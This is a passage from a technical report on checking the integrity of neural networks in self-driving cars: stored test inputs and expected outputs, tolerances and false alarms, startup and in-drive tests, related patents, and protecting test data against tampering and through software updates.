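where τ is the permitted delay and m a small margin. The test designer should then place the child further away than this distance, so that a sound module can avoid the collision. If the child has to appear closer, the test can require prompt, full braking rather than a stop in time. The patent does provide for part of this: braking limits may depend on the weather, and when the monitor alters a test input, it alters the acceptable range to match. Moving the child or wetting the road without adjusting the range would produce a false alarm or an undeserved pass.

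Engineers can store a safe range as well as the earlier answer, but the range can't replace the comparison with that answer. Suppose an approved module stops the simulated car 6 metres before the child, and the same module in a customer's car stops it 2.5 metres before the child. Both results are safe. But if cars without faults vary by only a few centimetres, something has gone wrong, and the next scene may leave less room. For a module that learns on the road, a change of that size may be legitimate, so the safe range is the more useful limit.

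### False alarms across a fleet

A narrower tolerance finds more faults. When Ahmed and Tahoori lowered the threshold for their one-image test from 0.0001 to 0.0000001, the test caught 100 per cent of damaged chips, up from between 99.1 and 99.7 per cent. But a narrower tolerance can also cause more false alarms, which add up when many sound cars take the test every day.

In an invented example, the monitor compares the car's planned sideways position at one moment with the stored one. In sound cars the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A deviation becomes unsafe at 20 cm. Each car runs 50 independent tests whenever it starts, and the fleet makes 300,000 starts a day, which comes to 15 million tests. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a sound module fails one test with probability

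p = 2 × (1 − Φ(t/σ)),

where t is the tolerance, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A start raises a false alarm if at least one of its 50 tests fails, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| Tolerance | Chance that a sound module fails one test | False alarms a day | Chance that a module shifted by 20 cm passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cm (3σ) | 1 in 370 | about 38,000 | 0.01% |
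| 12 cm (4σ) | 1 in 16,000 | about 950 | 0.4% |
| 15 cm (5σ) | 1 in 1.7 million | about 9 | 5% |
| 18 cm (6σ) | 1 in 507 million | about 0.03 | 25% |

With a tolerance of 12 cm, 950 owners a day would have a car that did not drive itself despite having no fault. At 18 cm this would happen about once a month, but the tolerance would be only 2 cm below the danger point. If a fault moves the path by 20 cm on average, the usual 3 cm variation will bring the result within 18 cm in a quarter of the tests, as the last column shows.

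Reducing the variation is better than choosing between these drawbacks. If identical software routines and a fixed seed reduced the standard deviation to 1 cm, a 6 cm tolerance would give the same 0.03 false alarms a day and leave a 14 cm margin.

The calculation depends heavily on deviations being normally distributed, and a planner's can easily not be. Its path may vary by millimetres on nearly every run and then jump by a metre when a close decision goes the other way. For an arbitrary distribution centred on zero with the same standard deviation, the chance of a deviation of 18 cm or more can be as high as (3/18)² = 1/36, which would mean more than 400,000 failed tests a day instead of 0.03. Engineers therefore need to look for such jumps in recorded results from sound cars, as well as calculating a standard deviation.

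Correlation between tests changes how failed tests are spread across starts, but not their expected number, which is 15 million times p. If all 50 tests in a start always passed or failed together, the 12 cm tolerance would stop about 19 sound cars a day rather than 950, with 50 failed tests in each.

Correlation between starts is more troublesome. The same chip running the same software often repeats its result exactly, so a car that fails today will fail tomorrow, and running the test again won't help. Suppose the fleet has 100,000 cars that each start three times a day, and each car's deviations are fixed. With a 12 cm tolerance, about 316 owners would get a false alarm at every start, again about 950 alarms a day.

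If all the cars also shared one chip type and one software version, and so had the same deviations, either every car would fail or none would. The chance of stopping the entire fleet would be about 0.3 per cent for each new set of tests. The daily average would still be 950, but no single day's count would be close to that. This is the easiest case to prevent, because a single run on one sound car before release would reveal the problem.

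## Running the check at startup and while driving

A startup check runs once, before the car moves. If a circuit breaks ten minutes later, the fault can go unnoticed until the next start unless the car also runs checks while driving. Testing at startup is easier because nothing in the car depends on the network's output yet. On the road, every test takes processor time that the network also needs for driving, and the test data must stay separate from the live data.

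### The order of tests at startup

*Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (Saxena, 2021), a set of slides by an NVIDIA engineer, pairs structural tests at "key-on" and "key-off" with periodic tests during the drive. A structural test examines a chip's circuits directly instead of running the car's own software. Typically, test circuitry inside the chip loads patterns of 0s and 1s into the registers, lets the logic run briefly and condenses the result into a short number, which it compares with a stored one. This overwrites the registers' contents, so the best time to run the test is before the car loads its networks.

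A sensible startup sequence would therefore be:

1. Secure boot starts the secure monitor.
2. Structural tests check the processors and memory.
3. The car loads its networks, and the monitor checks the signatures on the parameter files.
4. The monitor tests its own comparison program.
5. The networks process the test inputs, and the monitor compares the results with the expected outputs.
6. The monitor clears the networks' memory of the test, connects the live sensors and permits autonomous driving.

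This order also helps a mechanic find the cause of a failure. If steps 2 and 3 pass but step 5 fails, the likely causes are a faulty compiled network, a bad connection between components, or a broken circuit that the structural test missed. If the behaviour check ran first, a failure would have many more possible causes.

Step 4 is necessary because a broken comparison program might pass everything. To test the program, the monitor can submit a deliberately wrong output, such as a stop-sign box 30 pixels out of place, and confirm that the program rejects it. Safety engineers call such a hidden defect a latent fault, because it does no harm until something else also goes wrong. A single-point fault can cause danger by itself. The Qualcomm patent *Self-test during idle cycles for shader core of GPU* (Gulati, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) gives the detection targets for cars: at least 90, 97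 or 99 per cent of single-point faults and 60, 80 or 90 per cent of latent faults, depending on the safety level.

Tests at key-off can take minutes because nobody is waiting to drive. But their results may be hours old by the next start, and the car may have installed an update overnight. A key-off test can therefore supplement the startup check but not replace it.

The startup check can take just a few seconds. The mixed set of 41 inputs described earlier and its expected outputs occupy about 407 MB. At the assumed rate of 1 GB per second, the monitor could verify and decrypt them in 0.4 seconds. A network that processes 30 images per second would take another 1.4 seconds to run the inputs. The frame sequence for a module that tracks movement would add a second or two. The driver of a privately owned car could set off manually during the check, but a robotaxi would have to wait until it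 finished.

### Which events count as a start

Pressing the start button doesn't necessarily start the car's computer, which may have been running all night to watch for intruders or receive an update. It is therefore better to repeat the check after any event that reloads the network, restarts its processor or re-establishes a connection it depends on.

| Event | What may have changed | What to run before autonomous driving |
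|---|---|---|
| Cold boot | Programs, parameters, processor state and connections | The whole startup sequence |
| Wake from standby | Power, clocks and connections between chips; parameters may have stayed in memory | Signature checks on the copy in memory, then the full behaviour check |
| Restart of one processor during a drive | That processor's programs, parameters and state | The full behaviour check on that processor, while another system controls the car |
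| Software update | The network, or the software that runs it | The whole startup sequence, with expected outputs for the new version |

Waking from standby can cause faults even if the parameters never left memory. It is also the easiest event to overlook, because a carmaker might skip the check to save time when the parameters are still in memory. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars (recall 21V-846) because a communication error in a new software release could cause false collision warnings or unnecessary emergency braking. By Tesla's account, as reported at the time, two chips in the driving computer could lose contact when a car woke from a standby mode. The networks that process video then ran less regularly than they should have, and sometimes produced wrong speeds for other vehicles.

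If that account is right, a check at cold boot would have passed, because the chips had not yet lost contact. A check after waking might also have passed if it used only still images. A network can find every car in a single image and still get the cars' speeds wrong, because speed depends on how far objects move between frames and how much time passes between them.

The check most likely to expose this fault would have played a short recording through both chips at normal speed after the car woke. It would then have compared the calculated speeds with the stored ones. Repeating the check while driving might have caught a connection that failed later, though possibly after the car had already braked. These are inferences from the reported cause, not experimental results. They suggest that a test for such faults has to reproduce the timing of live data as well as its content.

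### Whole test frames between real ones

The simplest way to test a network while the car is driving is to give it a stored image between two camera images, such as one of the hardware-test images of Ruospo and colleagues. *Permanent Fault Detection for Imaging and Vision Hardware Accelerators* (2023), US patent application 2023/0326002, describes a complete system of this type for the chips that process a car's camera images.

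In that design, the car's memory holds several "golden" frames, which are images with known results. The test runs when the system powers on and then at regular intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds. The chip processes a golden frame as it would a camera frame. A signature generator then condenses the output into a checksum, and the chip passes only if this exactly matches the stored one. Like any exact comparison, this works only if the arithmetic gives identical results every time.

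The system can also add camera frames to its test set. If it passes one test immediately before a frame and another immediately after, it treats the frame as correctly processed and may store it with its checksum as a new test. All three independent claims include storing the frame or an analysis leading to that step, so a system that used only factory-supplied frames would fall outside the claims as published.

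But passing two tests doesn't prove that the result in between was right. Suppose a broken circuit affects only dark images, and both golden frames show daylight. The system could then store a faulty result from a night scene as the correct answer, and every later run with the same fault would pass. A temporary fault between the two tests could also corrupt the new answer, and a working chip would then fail later checks against it.

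In one version of the procedure, the system processes the full-size camera frame, records the checksum of the output, and then shrinks the frame for storage. When it later processes the smaller frame, the output will be different and the checksum will almost certainly not match. The application also describes shrinking the frame before processing it, which avoids the mismatch.

The module can process a test frame as an extra run or in place of a camera frame. An extra run needs spare computing capacity. Replacing a camera frame avoids that need but lengthens the gap between camera images from 33 to 67 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 metres. The longer gap is within the tolerance of three lost frames, or 100 milliseconds, that Saxena uses in one reliability model.

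The program that tracks objects must also account for the gap. If the car is closing on a vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second, the distance normally shrinks by 33 centimetres between frames, but across the gap it shrinks by 67 centimetres. If the program used the usual interval, it would calculate a closing speed of 20 metres per second, and the car might brake hard for no reason.

Tests can also run at random times. Thomas's *Real-time integrity check for GPU accelerated neural networks* describes "randomized" checks that insert test data into an autonomous vehicle's sensor stream and compare the network's output with a predetermined one. Unpredictable timing makes it harder for an intruder to restore the correct parameters just before each test and remove them afterwards.

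The disadvantage of randomness is that the wait for a particular test has no upper limit. Suppose each frame has a 1 in 30 chance of triggering a test, and the monitor picks one of six images at random. A particular image then comes up every six seconds on average, but about one wait in twenty is longer than 18 seconds. Shuffling the six images and running all of them before shuffling again keeps the order unpredictable and, at one test a second, limits the wait to about 12 seconds.

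### Test content inside a live frame

A monitor can also put a test object and the real scene in the same image. *Safety monitor for invalid image transform* (Kwong, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by AMD's subsidiary ATI Technologies (US 11,210,199), describes a monitor that sits between the driving application and the processor that analyses images. The monitor extends each camera image slightly with a strip at one side, and places a "known good object" in the strip, such as a person whom the system should recognise easily. The processor analyses the enlarged image as usual. If it finds the person in the strip, the monitor reports a pass, removes that person from the results and forwards the rest.

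The strip allows a test on every frame without interrupting the camera images. If it makes the image 10 per cent wider, a network that processes all parts of an image alike needs roughly 10 per cent more computation. At 30 frames per second, the monitor could go through six different test objects in 0.2 seconds.

The test detects changed parameters better than broken circuits. Many image networks apply the same weights everywhere in the picture, so a damaged weight can affect the strip as well as the road. But the processor may assign different parts of the image to different circuits. If the multiplier that handles the left edge is broken and the strip is on the right, the module may correctly detect the person in the strip but miss a cyclist on the left. Moving the strip from side to side would help if the engineers knew which circuits processed it in each position.

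In one version, the monitor uses only test objects that were also present in the previous camera image and copies them into the strip. If none was present, it sends the frame through without a test. On an empty road at night, the car might then go a long time without a test, a problem that using stored objects avoids.

*Functionally Safe Rationalization Check for Autonomous Vehicle Machine Learning Algorithms* (Garbacik, 2022) proposes inserting known data into a "target portion" of the live sensor data and comparing the output with what was inserted. FCA US, the American maker of Chrysler and Jeep, received patent 11,820,393 for the method in November 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Neil Garbacik*. Using part of the existing image avoids processing a larger one, but the test object may cover something real. Placing it over the sky or the car's own bonnet would be safer than placing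 it over the road ahead, but a pedestrian inserted in the sky would be an unusual input for a network that has learned where pedestrians normally appear.

NVIDIA's patent US 11,592,828, *Using neural networks to perform fault detection in autonomous driving applications* (Bramley, Shirvani and Saxena, 2023), describes applying test data ("motifs, watermarks, and/or signature inputs") to a network and comparing its predictions with the expected ones. The terms suggest that motifs and watermarks are added to other images, while a signature input is a complete test in itself. The comparison is meant to detect permanent, intermittent or transient faults in the hardware or software that runs the network. After a failure, the car can shut down the functions that depend on the network or switch to a backup.

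| Design | Legal status | What enters the live system | How the monitor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramley and colleagues | NVIDIA patent, granted in 2023 | Motifs, watermarks or signature inputs | Compares accuracy with a threshold, or predictions with expected ones |
| Thomas | Patent application | Test data in the sensor stream | Compares the output with a predetermined one |
| Garbacik | FCA US patent, granted in 2023 | Known data in part of the live input | Calculates accuracy from the output and the known data |
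| Kwong and colleagues | ATI Technologies patent, granted in 2021 | Known objects combined with the live image | Calculates the probability that the processor works correctly |
| *Permanent Fault Detection* | Patent application, published in 2023 | Whole stored frames before and after a live one | Requires identical checksums |

All five designs compare the output of a network or image processor with a known answer. Those in the accelerator application and the ATI patent mainly test for faulty processing, while Garbacik's mainly tests the accuracy of the driving feature. None of the five documents gives a measured detection rate in its abstract or claims, so the designs can't be ranked by effectiveness from those sections.

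### Tests in idle processor time

A processor that finishes one camera frame before the next arrives could run a test in the short gap. Gulati and colleagues use such gaps for structural tests of a graphics processor. When the graphics processor becomes idle, its own circuitry saves the current state to memory and starts a self-test without waiting for instructions from the main processor. The test is divided into short slices. If real work arrives during a slice, the graphics processor stops the test, does the work and later restarts that slice.

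The same schedule would suit a behaviour check, with each slice running a few layers of the network on a test image. Suppose a network takes 28 milliseconds to process a frame and frames arrive every 33.3 milliseconds, which leaves a gap of 5.3 milliseconds. If engineers divide a 28-millisecond test into seven slices of 4 milliseconds, the processor can complete one image in seven frames, or 0.23 seconds, and six images in 1.4 seconds. If the slices took 6 milliseconds, the next frame would interrupt each one and force it to restart, so the test would never finish.

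Heavy traffic can also use up the idle processor time the test relies on, because some driving software does more work when there are more objects to follow. A car in a crowded city centre might then run the test least often where it is most likely to miss a pedestrian. The monitor therefore needs a deadline after which it either takes processor time for the test or treats the missing result as a failure.

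Some chips could test themselves between smaller steps of the calculation. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* describes two tests that run every time the chip loads a new group of weights. The first test feeds in 1 everywhere, so each column of the chip adds up its weights. If the weights total 9, for example, the chip adds a stored value of −9 and should get 0. The second test feeds in −1 everywhere and subtracts another 1, which gives −10. In binary, 9 and −10 are exact opposites (00001001 and 11110110 in eight bits), so each output line has to carry a 0 in one test and a 1 in the other, and a line stuck at either value makes one of the results wrong.

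The third test uses the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 to check whether the chip has paired a weight with the wrong input, and the fourth checks how inputs pass from one column to the next. The four tests start in consecutive clock cycles, do not change the weights and find a fault before the real calculation begins. In simulations of a small array, they detected 88.7 per cent of faults after the first layer of ResNet-50 and 94.2 per cent once more layers had supplied more varied weights. If a chip reloads its weights for each camera frame, all four tests repeat 30 times a second. The method needs extra circuitry, so a carmaker could not add it to existing cars through an update.

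### Keeping test data out of the driving

Contamination occurs when test data affect how the car perceives or responds to real traffic. In the most direct case, the planner receives a pedestrian detection from a stored test input and brakes the car on an empty road. To prevent this, the monitor must separate test results from real ones before any other program acts on them.

Kwong and colleagues attach a record of the test objects' positions to each enlarged image, and a filter uses it to remove those objects from the results. If the output is a count of objects, the filter has to subtract the test objects. If it is a histogram, a tally of how many pixels have each brightness, the monitor has to subtract the test strip's contribution. In the granted patent, however, these corrections appear only in dependent claims. Claim 1 covers combining test objects with a live image and calculating a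 confidence value, whether or not the objects are removed afterwards.

Filtering can remove a test object from the list of detections, but it can't undo the object's effect on the network's output for the rest of the image. Many networks combine information from the whole scene, so a bright stop sign in the test strip might change the network's confidence in a faint one on the road. The scene can also affect the test result. The network may recognise the test person slightly less confidently in fog than in sunshine, and the tolerance has to allow for that. A band of blank pixels between the strip and the scene reduces effects across the border but not those that spread through the whole image. Whole test frames avoid the problem if the network has no memory of earlier frames.

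Many driving networks do have such a memory. It lets them estimate speeds and remember a pedestrian who has stepped behind a van. The calculation for frame t is

(yₜ, hₜ) = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the camera image, yₜ the output, and h the state, meaning the numbers that the network carries from one frame to the next. If the monitor simply inserted a test image, its output would depend on the traffic of the last few seconds, and the car would carry the test scene into its next real frame.

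To avoid this, the monitor saves the live state hₜ₋₁ and loads a stored state h\* that belongs to the test. It then runs the test image x\* to obtain

(y, h) = f(x\*, h\*).

The computer compares y with the expected output, and preferably h with an expected state as well, because an error in h might not appear in the output until several frames later. Finally, it discards h, restores hₜ₋₁ and continues with the next camera image. Assuming the state takes up 200 MB and the computer can copy 100 GB per second, saving and restoring it takes 4 milliseconds, or 12 per cent of the time between frames.

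The computer can avoid copying the live state by keeping the test state in a separate area of memory and directing the network to it during the test. However, the test then can't reveal damage to the memory cells that hold the live state, because it doesn't use them. If a planner starts from random numbers, the monitor should restore the live random-number generator after a test with a fixed seed, or the planner may keep reusing the same sequence.

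The tracker is usually a separate program with its own memory. It links detections from successive frames and may keep an object for a while after the detector stops reporting it, in case something is blocking the view. A single test pedestrian could therefore affect the car for several frames. The monitor has to remove test objects before they reach the tracker, because deleting them from the tracker's output would leave them in its memory. Testing the tracker itself requires saving and restoring its memory, as with the network.

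If the on-board learning program collects test images along with real ones, the module may learn to give the expected outputs on those particular images. It would then keep passing the check even if its performance on other scenes got worse. For the same reason, the recordings that cars send back to the manufacturer should also exclude test images.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

Testing more often finds faults sooner but takes more computation. Suppose a network processes f camera frames per second and r test images per second, with n test images in rotation. If only one of the images reveals a particular fault, the fault can stay hidden for up to

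T = n / r seconds,

and the tests increase the network's work by a fraction

L = r / f.

Multiplying the two gives L × T = n / f. For six images at 30 frames per second, the product is 0.2 seconds however often the tests run, so halving the longest wait doubles the extra work.

| Test images per second | Extra computation | Longest wait | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 6 seconds | 167 m |
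| 3.3 | 11% | 1.8 seconds | 50 m |
| 10 | 33% | 0.6 seconds | 17 m |
| 30 | 100% | 0.2 seconds | 5.6 m |

The second row matches an example in *Fault Detection in Parallel Hardware*, a patent application that suggests a vehicle might spend 10 per cent of its operating time on hardware tests. Prosecution Insights' record of the case, *Fault Detection in Parallel Hardware* (2026), shows that NVIDIA filed the application in May 2023 and that a US examiner rejected the claims again in May 2026.

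Under ISO 26262, the car must detect a fault and reach a safe condition within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from the fault's occurrence to a possible hazardous event if nothing reacts. *Permanent Fault Detection for Imaging and Vision Hardware Accelerators* gives a range of 100 to 200 milliseconds for motor vehicles. Saxena's example is an interval of 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 75 mph travels 11 feet. At one test a second, a rotation of six images takes six seconds, at least 30 times as long as these intervals. Even if testing doubled the network's work, detection would take the full 200 milliseconds and leave no time to react. If the reaction took 50 milliseconds, the six tests would have to finish in 150, which would require 40 test images a second and 133 per cent extra computation.

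One test per interval is enough only if that test can reveal every fault the check is supposed to find. The accelerator application gives an example of one test frame every 100 milliseconds, at which rate rotating through six frames would take 0.6 seconds. The application also allows several frames within one interval and proposes shrinking them to save time. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so running all six in 0.2 seconds would add about 25 per cent to the work, instead of the 100 per cent added by full-size frames. But processing a smaller image may use different software routines and leave some circuits untested.

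Hardware patterns save more computation because the monitor can read their results after the first layer and skip the rest of the network. In ResNet-50, the first layer performs about 118 million multiplications for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 3 per cent of the network's roughly 4.1 billion. If a driving network had similar proportions, six first-layer tests every 0.2 seconds would add about 3 per cent to its work. These tests would check the multipliers frequently but would not show whether the later layers still had the right weights.

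The right interval also depends on the hazard. A fault that creates a phantom obstacle can make the car brake almost at once, while one that hides a pedestrian 150 metres away leaves more time to detect it. With good tyres on a dry road and a 0.2-second delay, a car needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so there are 3.4 seconds to find the fault before the car must start braking. That would take about 1.8 test images a second, or 6 per cent extra computation. Engineers also have to design for the case where a pedestrian steps out 55 metres ahead just as the fault begins, which leaves no time to find the fault.

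For the shortest intervals, cars therefore need continuous protection, such as error-correcting memory or duplicate computation. Saxena reports tests in which researchers exposed NVIDIA chips to a neutron beam to cause temporary faults. With error correction active in both types of memory, no fault produced an undetected wrong result. Saxena adds periodic tests because error correction doesn't detect all permanent faults.

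Saxena puts the raw rate of temporary faults at tens of thousands of FIT and that of permanent faults at hundreds, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each making three 20-minute trips a day, drives 36.5 million hours a year. At 200 FIT, it would have about seven permanent faults a year. If the check runs only at startup, a fault that occurs during a trip stays hidden for an average of 10 minutes of driving, or 73 minutes a year across the fleet. With one test a second and six images in rotation, a fault stays hidden for 3 seconds on average, and the yearly total falls to about 22 seconds. This assumes that the tests can detect every fault, so the real benefit would be smaller. Tests this slow can't meet the fault-tolerant time interval, but they could still eliminate most of the time cars spend driving with a hidden permanent fault.

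Testing more often also creates more chances for false alarms. The fleet in the earlier example would run 360 million tests a day while driving, compared with 15 million at startup. If the variation followed a normal distribution, a tolerance of five standard deviations would cause about 200 false alarms a day, and a tolerance of six would cause fewer than one.

### What regulations require and what manufacturers disclose

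UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires self-checks that detect failures and confirm the system's performance at all times. Its example is checking that the system has, since the vehicle started, detected an object at least as far away as its declared detection range. This check uses real traffic, so it includes the sensors, which stored images bypass. But it can't begin until a suitable object appears, and detecting one distant lorry is little evidence of how well the network recognises a child.

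National and state rules also don't specify methods in detail. Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles requires an extended check of the vehicle before each day's operation. California requires autonomous vehicles to alert the operator when they detect a failure of the autonomous technology. Neither rule prescribes stored test inputs, expected outputs or a testing interval for neural networks. A carmaker could use a behaviour-integrity check as part of its evidence of compliance, but could also rely on other methods.

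NVIDIA engineers have written patents and slides on self-testing and worked with Ruospo and colleagues on test images. Qualcomm has patented tests for idle processors, and Tesla's head of AI has described comparing two copies of a network, as mentioned earlier. But none of these patents, papers and talks identifies a production car that tests its driving networks against stored expected outputs, either at startup or on the road. Manufacturers may run such tests without publishing them, since they have good reasons to keep the details of a security check private.

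## Protecting the test data and keeping it valid through updates

Someone could buy a car and take its computer apart to learn the details of a check, so keeping those details private isn't enough, and the test data also need protection inside the vehicle. The data also go out of date when the network is updated. Each new version gives slightly different outputs, so it can fail a check against the previous version's stored answers even if it drives better.

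### What an intruder could change

An intruder who has altered a driving module can get it past the check by altering the check as well.

| Part of the check | What an intruder could do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Replace hard scenes with easy ones, or study them in advance | Signature against replacement, encryption against reading |
| Expected outputs | Store the altered module's own outputs as the right answers | Signature |
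| Tolerances | Widen a limit from 4 pixels to 400 | Signature |
| Comparison program | Make it report a pass every time | Secure boot and a separate processor |
| Verdict | Forge a pass, or resend yesterday's | Authenticated message that is valid only once |

Jantz and Seltzer encrypt the stored data as well as signing them, because a signature exposes any change but leaves the data readable. Encryption alone would not reliably expose changes. With some common methods, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file, so an intruder could alter a tolerance without being able to read it. Jantz and Seltzer's description allows the monitor to verify and decrypt in either order, but claim 1 puts verification first, which is safer because the monitor never decrypts data of unknown origin.

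The two methods also differ in what an intruder gains by extracting a key from the car. The manufacturer's public key can't be used to forge signatures. The decryption key is secret, and if every car has the same one, extracting it from a single car exposes the whole fleet's tests. Giving each car its own key limits the damage, but less so if all the cars contain the same test scenes.

Jantz and Seltzer suggest storing the test data in secure elements, chips designed to resist tampering. These chips usually have very little memory, far less than the 407 MB needed for the mixed set of 41 test inputs and their answers. The car can instead keep the encrypted files in ordinary memory and use the secure element for the keys, the version number and a hash of each file. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 41 inputs and 41 answers take up 2,624 bytes. An intruder could still delete the files, so the monitor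 has to treat a missing test as a failed one.

The verdict must be protected on its way to the driving program. That program can send the monitor a new random number with each request. The monitor returns its verdict, the number, and a code calculated from both using a secret key. The driving program rejects a pass recorded the day before because it contains the wrong number.

Despite these protections, test inputs are exposed while a test is running. The monitor has to decrypt each image before the network can process it, and the network runs on a large graphics processor outside the secure element. An intruder who controls that processor can see every test image that reaches it.

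### Why a fixed test set can be answered from memory

If the monitor uses the same 41 inputs at every start, an intruder with this access can see them all by watching one start. Altered software could then return the stored answers for those inputs and use the damaged network for everything else. Memorised answers are a bigger problem for a learning module than for a fixed network, because the signature check should expose changes to a fixed network's parameters. To keep a module from learning the test images by itself, Jantz and Seltzer propose that the car discard live sensor data to which the monitor has added test content.

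Choosing the inputs at random makes memorising them slower. Suppose the car stores 1,000 scenes, which take up about 6.2 GB before compression, and the monitor draws 40 for each start. After k starts, an intruder who records everything has seen on average a share of

1 − 0.96ᵏ

of the scenes. That is half of them after 17 starts and 90 per cent after 57. But 90 per cent is not enough if one unfamiliar scene can expose the damage, because the next 40 scenes will almost certainly include one. It takes about 100 starts before the intruder has an even chance of having seen all 40. At three starts a day, random selection gives about a month of protection, and the manufacturer can extend it by replacing some of the scenes with each update.

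However, a random draw can miss a fault. If only 10 of the 1,000 scenes reveal a particular fault, a draw of 40 misses all of them about two times in three. A fixed set that included one of those 10 would catch the fault at every start. The monitor should run a small fixed set every time and add a random selection to it.

In November 2026, Hoque and colleagues reported that test inputs that reveal more changes are also easier to recognise, although they studied models outsourced to other companies rather than models in cars. If the same is true in vehicles, boundary inputs are a poor defence against an intruder who expects them. They remain useful for finding broken circuits and faulty updates, which nobody is trying to conceal. A large and changing collection of ordinary scenes may be better for detecting tampering with a learning module, even though each scene reveals less.

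### Altered inputs and their answers

The monitor can also make many tests from one recording by altering it. Jantz and Seltzer list alterations including changing the position, type, speed or direction of objects, adding new objects, adding noise, and changing the brightness or shadows. They do not explain in the patent how to adjust the acceptable results to match, and for some alterations there is no formula for doing so.

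Shifting the whole picture is the easiest case. In the earlier stop-sign example, the edges of the box were at pixels 412, 118, 468 and 174. If the monitor shifts the picture 64 pixels right and 32 down, the expected edges are

412 + 64, 118 + 32, 468 + 64, 174 + 32 = 476, 150, 532, 206.

Even here, a sound detector may not give exactly the shifted answer. Many detectors halve the resolution of the image several times, and after five halvings each cell of the coarsest grid covers 32 pixels. A shift of 32 or 64 pixels moves the sign by whole cells, so the network repeats nearly the same calculation. A shift of 10 pixels changes the sign's position within the cells, which may slightly change the box and confidence. Shifts in steps of 32 pixels, up to 128 in each direction, give 9 × 9 = 81 versions of one picture. To avoid blank strips at the edges, engineers can store a slightly larger picture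 and have the monitor crop it differently each time. Networks that relate every part of an image to every other part may respond less predictably to a shift, so engineers would have to measure the variation before setting the tolerance.

Moving a single object takes more care. Suppose a lidar recording shows a pedestrian 10 metres away as 400 points. If the monitor moves the pedestrian to 20 metres, the expected position also moves 10 metres further away. But a lidar would record only about 100 points at that distance, because the spacing between its beams doubles both horizontally and vertically. The monitor must thin out the pedestrian's points, remove any other points that the pedestrian now hides, and fill the gap left behind. Otherwise, a sound network might fail the test because the altered data doesn't resemble anything a lidar could record.

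If engineers move the pedestrian in a planner test, they can update the safe range by recalculating the distance within which the car must stop, using the braking formula from the earlier example of a child in the road. They can get the exact new expected path only by running the approved planner.

Lighting causes the same difficulty for a detector. A darker picture still has the stop sign in the same place, so the class and the box should hardly change, but the confidence can change a lot. For example, the invented sign classifier described earlier computes z = 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 1, and a positive z means "stop sign". Suppose darkening the picture halves both inputs.

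| Test input | z in the original picture | z in the darker picture | Result from a sound classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign (2, 2) | 4.000 | 1.500 | Still "stop sign", but confidence falls from 98% to 82% |
| Just inside the boundary (0.5, 0.26) | 0.010 | −0.495 | Changes from "stop sign" to "speed limit" |

Anyone can calculate the new answer by hand for a model with three parameters, but for a network with many millions, the only way to get it is to run an approved copy. The copy in the car can't supply the answer because it is the one under test. The monitor could accept any confidence as long as the class and box were right, but it would then miss faults that show mainly in the confidence.

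It is better to calculate these answers before release. Engineers can choose ten brightness levels for each of 20 scenes, run all 200 pictures through the approved network on a reference computer, and store the resulting lists of objects. The car needs only these 200 short lists and the 20 original pictures. It can darken the pictures itself if its program produces exactly the same pixels as the one in the laboratory. With the 81 shifts, the 20 pictures provide 16,200 tests. Engineers must leave out any brightness level at which the approved network fails, because a picture that is too dark no longer shows the sign.

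Such changes make boundary inputs and hardware patterns unsuitable for their tests. Darkening the boundary input in the table moved it far from the boundary, and a hardware pattern depends on exact pixel values. The monitor can choose among these inputs and patterns at random but should not alter them.

### One version for the module, its answers and its tolerances

A downloaded update gives the manufacturer a chance to approve the new module and its test data together. A sound procedure has six steps:

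1. Engineers test the new network, including the converted version that will run in the car, and approve it.
2. They run the test inputs on fault-free reference hardware for each type of chip in the fleet, record the answers and set the tolerances.
3. They make a list with the version number, the chip type, the software libraries, and the hashes of the network, test inputs, answers and tolerances, and sign it.
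4. The car installs everything on the list in spare memory, while the old version stays ready for use.
5. The monitor verifies the list and runs the new network on its test inputs, without letting its outputs reach the steering or brakes.
6. If the network passes, the car switches to the new version and keeps the old one, together with its own test data, for rollback.

The signed list in step 3 prevents mismatched files. Suppose a new detector draws its boxes 6 pixels wider on each side, which makes no difference to the driving. If the updated cars kept the old expected outputs and a 4-pixel tolerance, they would all fail the check. A car that went back to the old detector but kept the new expected outputs would fail too. Signing each file separately wouldn't prevent either mistake, because every file is genuine. It also wouldn't stop an intruder from combining a new network with an old,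 wider set of tolerances that the manufacturer once signed.

Rollback is useful after a bad update, but an intruder could also use it to reinstall an old version with a known weakness. To prevent this, the secure element can store the lowest version number that the car may accept. During an update from version 7 to version 8, that number stays at 7. Once the manufacturer is satisfied with version 8, it can send a signed instruction to raise the number to 8. The car will then refuse version 7, even though its signature is still valid, so the manufacturer can no longer roll back to it. It therefore makes sense to wait for some experience with version 8 on the road before raising the number, unless the weakness in version 7 is serious.

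Replacing test data also makes each update's download larger. In the mixed set described earlier, the car can keep the pictures of the 20 everyday scenes and replace only their short answers. The boundary inputs and the hardware pattern must be replaced because they depend on the network's parameters, and so must the large first-layer answer. The replacements total about 283 MB before compression. Generating the boundary inputs takes little time compared with approval. Even at 193 seconds per image, the slower of the two times mentioned earlier, 20 images take just over an hour. NVIDIA's *Patching deployed deep neural networks for autonomous machine applications* (2022), a patent application, says that training, testing and validating a driving network takes six months to a year or more in some cases. One reason it gives is that carmakers may require a retrained network to keep the behaviour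 they observed over thousands of test miles.

NVIDIA proposes leaving the approved network unchanged and adding a small "patch" network for situations the original handles badly. If the original has trouble with electric scooters, for instance, engineers train a patch on scooters while keeping the original parameters fixed. Another program then decides which network's output the car should use. Much of the old test data could remain valid because the patch does not feed into the original network, but engineers would need to add tests for the patch and for the program that chooses between outputs. In one version, software merges the two networks into larger layers and fills the unwanted connections with zeros. Adding zeros doesn't change a sum, but a larger calculation may use different routines and round differently, so engineers would need to measure the original network's outputs again.

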